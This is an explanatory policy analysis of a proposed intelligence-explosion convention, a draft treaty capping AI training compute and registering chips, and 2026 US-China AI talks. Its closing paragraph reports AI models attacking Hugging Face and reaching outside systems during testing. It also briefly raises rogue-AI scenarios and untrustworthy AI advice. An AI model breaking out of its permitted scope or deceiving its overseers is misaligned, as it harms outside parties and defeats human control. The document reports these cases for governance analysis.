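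### A convention at the start of an intelligence explosion

In a 2026 note for Forethought, Will MacAskill suggests waiting. He calls the note a work in progress and does not currently plan to take the idea further. Unlike his proposal for an international project to build AGI, this plan would leave development with the companies and set an occasion for governments to negotiate.

Governments would first define a threshold that marks the start of the intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide when AI had crossed it, using AI benchmarks, AI investment figures and macroeconomic indicators as guidelines. The United States would promise to pause frontier development for one month at that point and host a convention to draft treaties. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights or do anything similarly aggressive. MacAskill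 expects that the United States would probably still make the final decisions, and notes that it wrote almost all of the United Nations Charter.

The delegates would discuss limits on AI development and the problems MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to bring, such as how to protect democracy once governments can automate their armies and police.

If the panel acted too early, political leaders might not believe that an intelligence explosion was near, and AI systems would be less able to help delegates think through the problems. If it acted too late, AI might already be hard to control, or one country might be so far ahead that it had no reason to bargain. MacAskill wants the convention to meet while other countries can still credibly threaten to withhold essential equipment, steal model weights or retaliate with nuclear weapons.

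The evidence that finally convinces politicians may come from systems that are already dangerous. Experts might also disagree about whether the threshold has been reached. By November 2026 Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement was already happening across the industry, but he meant that AI was helping with research, not doing it alone. A panel meeting that month would have had to decide whether this was enough, with most of the evidence held inside the companies. Macroeconomic indicators would have been little help, since a developer can automate much of its own research before national growth figures change.

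A commenter on the note worried that a panel might declare an intelligence explosion because AI had passed some benchmark, even though progress was not exploding. Governments might also wait for an explosion that never came and neglect the dangers of gradual progress. But the commenter thought this uncertainty had one advantage, since countries that doubt an explosion will happen might make larger concessions because they expect never to have to honour them.

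### Whether a one-month pause would work

The plan suits an intelligence explosion that builds up over several months or a few years, which MacAskill considers most likely. If it took only days or weeks, the delegates could arrive too late. Suppose the pause starts six weeks after the threshold is crossed. If AI has doubled the speed of research, developers make as much progress in those six weeks as they would have made in 12 weeks at the old pace. If AI has made research ten times as fast, they make 60 weeks' worth. MacAskill suggests that governments could agree beforehand to start the pause immediately. That would remove the diplomatic delay, but the panel would still need time to gather evidence and reach a decision.

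The United States would also need a lead of more than a month. American companies would not gain on each other, because they would all stop together. But if Chinese models are only 90 days behind, as some estimate, a month's pause would use up a third of the American lead unless China paused too. MacAskill hopes governments would extend the convention if they needed more time, but an extension to three months would use up the whole lead. The plan therefore depends heavily on verifying that China has stopped, and the note does not explain how to do that within a month.

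The leading country has an obvious reason to break its promise to pause, because continuing might give it enormous power. MacAskill replies that a pause would make other countries less likely to steal its model weights, cut off its supplies or attack first. He also thinks that political leaders will be uneasy about an intelligence explosion, which could threaten their positions, and that a month's delay is a small loss compared with the wealth to come. These are reasons to pause only if leaders believe both that the explosion is near and that their rivals' threats are serious.

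MacAskill suggests that AI researchers could add pressure by forming a union whose members would refuse to do machine learning research if the United States broke its promise. That threat would be strong today, but it would weaken as AI took over more of the research, and the threshold is supposed to mark the point at which AI is doing so.

A treaty drafted at the convention might also fail once development resumed and the United States pulled further ahead. MacAskill says the United States might honor it anyway, or the treaty could require an international collaboration to carry out all further development. However, late agreements fared badly in the Intelligence Rising games.

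MacAskill thinks the most compelling alternative is to negotiate rules on all these subjects as soon as possible. He prefers to wait because negotiators will know more later and have better AI to help them. He also expects a planned convention to encourage earlier work, as people often draft most of a new country's constitution before the constitutional convention meets.

### A treaty to stop before superintelligence

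In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, proposed a treaty that would take effect much earlier. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous abilities, so governments should set cautious limits well before that point. They also think waiting would let AI chips spread to more places and give states time to build secret data centres. They want the halt to last until people have solved the main problems of alignment, which could take decades.

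Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis had already proposed a worldwide ban in 2023. Under their plan, a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban such work everywhere else. Scher and colleagues' treaty has a similar ban but no shared laboratory, although they suggest that a globally monitored project could be one condition for lifting the restrictions.

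The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The treaty would limit the computing used in training:

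- Developers could carry out training runs of less than 10<sup>22</sup> operations freely.
- They would have to report runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations before starting and use only methods on an approved list.
- Runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.
- Further training of models that already exist could use no more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

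For the middle group, the draft treaty requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The commentary printed with it contradicts this, describing only a duty to report. The difference matters a great deal to developers because a right of approval would let either government stop any substantial training run in the world.

The limit is a tenth of the EU's notification threshold. Training Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, took about 38 times the limit. Scher and colleagues set it low to leave a margin for better training methods. They would prefer to limit a model's abilities directly, but nobody can measure those before training.

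### Locating and monitoring the chips

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the world's AI chips are. The treaty covers any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to find these groups, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

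Companies and officials would not always report honestly, so governments would also use intelligence agencies, sales records, data on electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the declared facilities to check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant features on the chips could eventually replace some of this access.

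A simple calculation shows why the treaty ignores smaller groups of chips. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so 16 of them, working at full speed without a break, would reach the legal limit in:

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about two years

Real training is slower because chips rarely work at full speed. Someone could cheat by combining many small groups of chips, so the treaty also counts chips in different places as one group if fast connections link them or they work on the same task.

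### Limits on research and the staged introduction

A limit on computing alone would gradually fail as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which nobody has to report, could match today's runs of 10<sup>24</sup> after about 4.2 years, since 3<sup>4.2</sup> ≈ 100. A single breakthrough could shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

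The treaty would therefore ban research that advances frontier AI or makes the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so governments could interview many of them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on the rest. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in a reported training run, they would also have evidence of banned research.

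Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty, so they propose introducing it in stages. Countries would start with transparency and confidence-building measures, then add restrictions as their leaders became more concerned. Arms control has often developed this way. But gradual introduction conflicts with the argument for stopping early, because AI may become dangerous while the treaty is still in its early stages.

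In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that once a trained model could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. By the end of 2026, models could find zero-day flaws without help, and OpenAI said it had an automated research intern. It isn't clear that either has reached the level they feared, but a treaty signed now would probably need at least some of the more invasive controls they had hoped to avoid.

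### Objections to the treaty

States could verify limits on chips more easily than limits on research. Large data centres use a lot of power and advanced chips come from only a few factories, but a few people can develop a better algorithm in an office. The 1991 START treaty limited US and Soviet nuclear arms, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. Inspectors can recognise a missile by sight, but a chip doing banned work looks the same as one answering customers' questions.

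Inspection could also help spies. American companies already fear that China will steal their models, and the treaty would bring Chinese inspectors into the data centres that run them. The draft bars inspectors from removing storage devices or data and requires logs of what they see. These rules would make theft harder, but a determined intelligence service would still learn a lot about the buildings, the staff and the security.

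Enforcement is most doubtful against the two leading members, the United States and China. The Executive Council can approve surprise inspections only by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on satellites and spies, which the treaty deliberately allows.

If a country openly tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could go as far as disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues point out that chips are easier to monitor and strike when they are in a few declared places, and they think this would deter cheating. Disrupting a project might start a war, particularly if a government acted on bad intelligence against a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues accept that risk because they consider a single uncontrolled superintelligence as dangerous as a full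 nuclear war.

A decades-long halt would also delay whatever better AI could contribute to medicine, science and economic growth. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models, and that the exceptions would allow safer specialised systems to improve. These measures would preserve many of today's benefits but few of the larger ones developers expect from AGI.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. But the case for a halt also depends on how far it would reduce that danger and what dangers it would create. Someone who expects alignment research to succeed within a few years has much less reason to accept the treaty than someone who thinks it will take decades, and could also reasonably worry that the halt would be hard to end, because the United States and China would each have a veto over loosening the limits.

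They also don't favour a short pause in which AI does much of the alignment work. They think this might succeed if a cautious developer tried it, but early AGI systems may be unable to solve the hardest problems, or may not be trustworthy enough to be given the job. MacAskill's convention relies on AI less, for policy advice, but its delegates would still need a way to tell whether that advice was honest.

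### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed.

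The contacts resumed around Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that officials had just held an AI dialogue even though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, observed that the visit ended without a formal AI agreement. Instead, each government published its own list of what the two sides had agreed.

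These lists contain the only written commitments on AI that both governments are known to have published from the two summits. According to the Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries would establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the Chinese one, is almost identical. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese list calls it AI.

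Neither commitment limits what a developer can train. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other. The channel could still be valuable in a crisis like the one in RAND's *Robot Insurgency* exercise, where American players had to decide whether China or a rogue AI was attacking them.

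Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and what happened there is known mainly from each side's account. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation. People outside the talks can't tell what guardrails Trump meant, but he may have meant a few narrow rules between the two countries, which would not contradict his opposition to global regulation.

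The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes. In the same sentence, he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which is a much weaker rule because it would leave smaller attacks to machines. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

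Even a clear rule on military decisions would do little to advance either MacAskill's plan or the treaty, since both countries could obey it while racing to build superintelligence. The September commitments are more useful because they resemble the confidence-building measures that Scher and colleagues would start with, and because officials could use the dialogue to discuss what should trigger a convention. But neither government has publicly proposed a threshold, a pause or a register of chips.

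The American view of the race is also a serious obstacle. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent abroad. These controls may preserve the lead that MacAskill's pause requires, but they also give Chinese companies a reason to hide the chips the treaty's inspectors would need to find.

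### What developers would have to disclose

Both plans would need information that developers now mostly don't share. Scher and colleagues specify much of this information, but MacAskill does not, so the entries below for his convention list what it would seem to require.

| Stage | Convention | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Research | How much research AI does and how far it speeds up progress | Which methods staff are working on, with interviews to check |
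| Before training | The size and planned date of the next frontier run | All code and data, and the expected computing, for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
| During training | Proof that frontier runs have stopped for the month | Any changes to the procedure, and saved copies of the model on request |
| Internal use | The abilities of unreleased models and what staff use them for | Whether chips are running existing models or training new ones |
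| At all stages | Enough about the location and use of chips to verify a pause | A full register of large groups of chips |

The convention depends most on disclosure during research and internal use, because AI would probably cross the threshold inside a company before the public had access to the model responsible. The panel would need regular figures that it could compare across companies. California's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use would be too infrequent if research were speeding up sharply, and they don't have to measure the pace of research. A developer would also have an incentive to underreport its automation, since reporting accurately could lead to a halt in its work. Embedded evaluators who reported to the panel could check the figures.

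The treaty would rely more on disclosure before training and would start with the owners of chips, including cloud companies that develop no frontier models themselves. Requiring all of a run's code and data would be very intrusive, and the coalition's technical staff would share information about declared runs with both governments. The approved list of methods would limit the harm, because the runs developers could legally carry out would contain fewer valuable secrets.

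A pause would fail if governments waited until the panel declared an intelligence explosion to start looking for chips. Scher and colleagues allow 120 days to locate and register them, four times as long as MacAskill's pause. Governments that prefer MacAskill's plan would therefore need to build much of the treaty's monitoring system in advance, even if they rejected the treaty's limits on training.

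The incident channel requires less information, but sooner. OpenAI did not acknowledge that its models had attacked Hugging Face until days after Hugging Face announced the attack. If the target had been a Chinese bank, an American official answering a call from Beijing might not have known that an American model was responsible. For the channel to be useful, developers would have to tell their own government within hours of suspecting that a model under test had reached outside systems, even if they were still working out what it had done.
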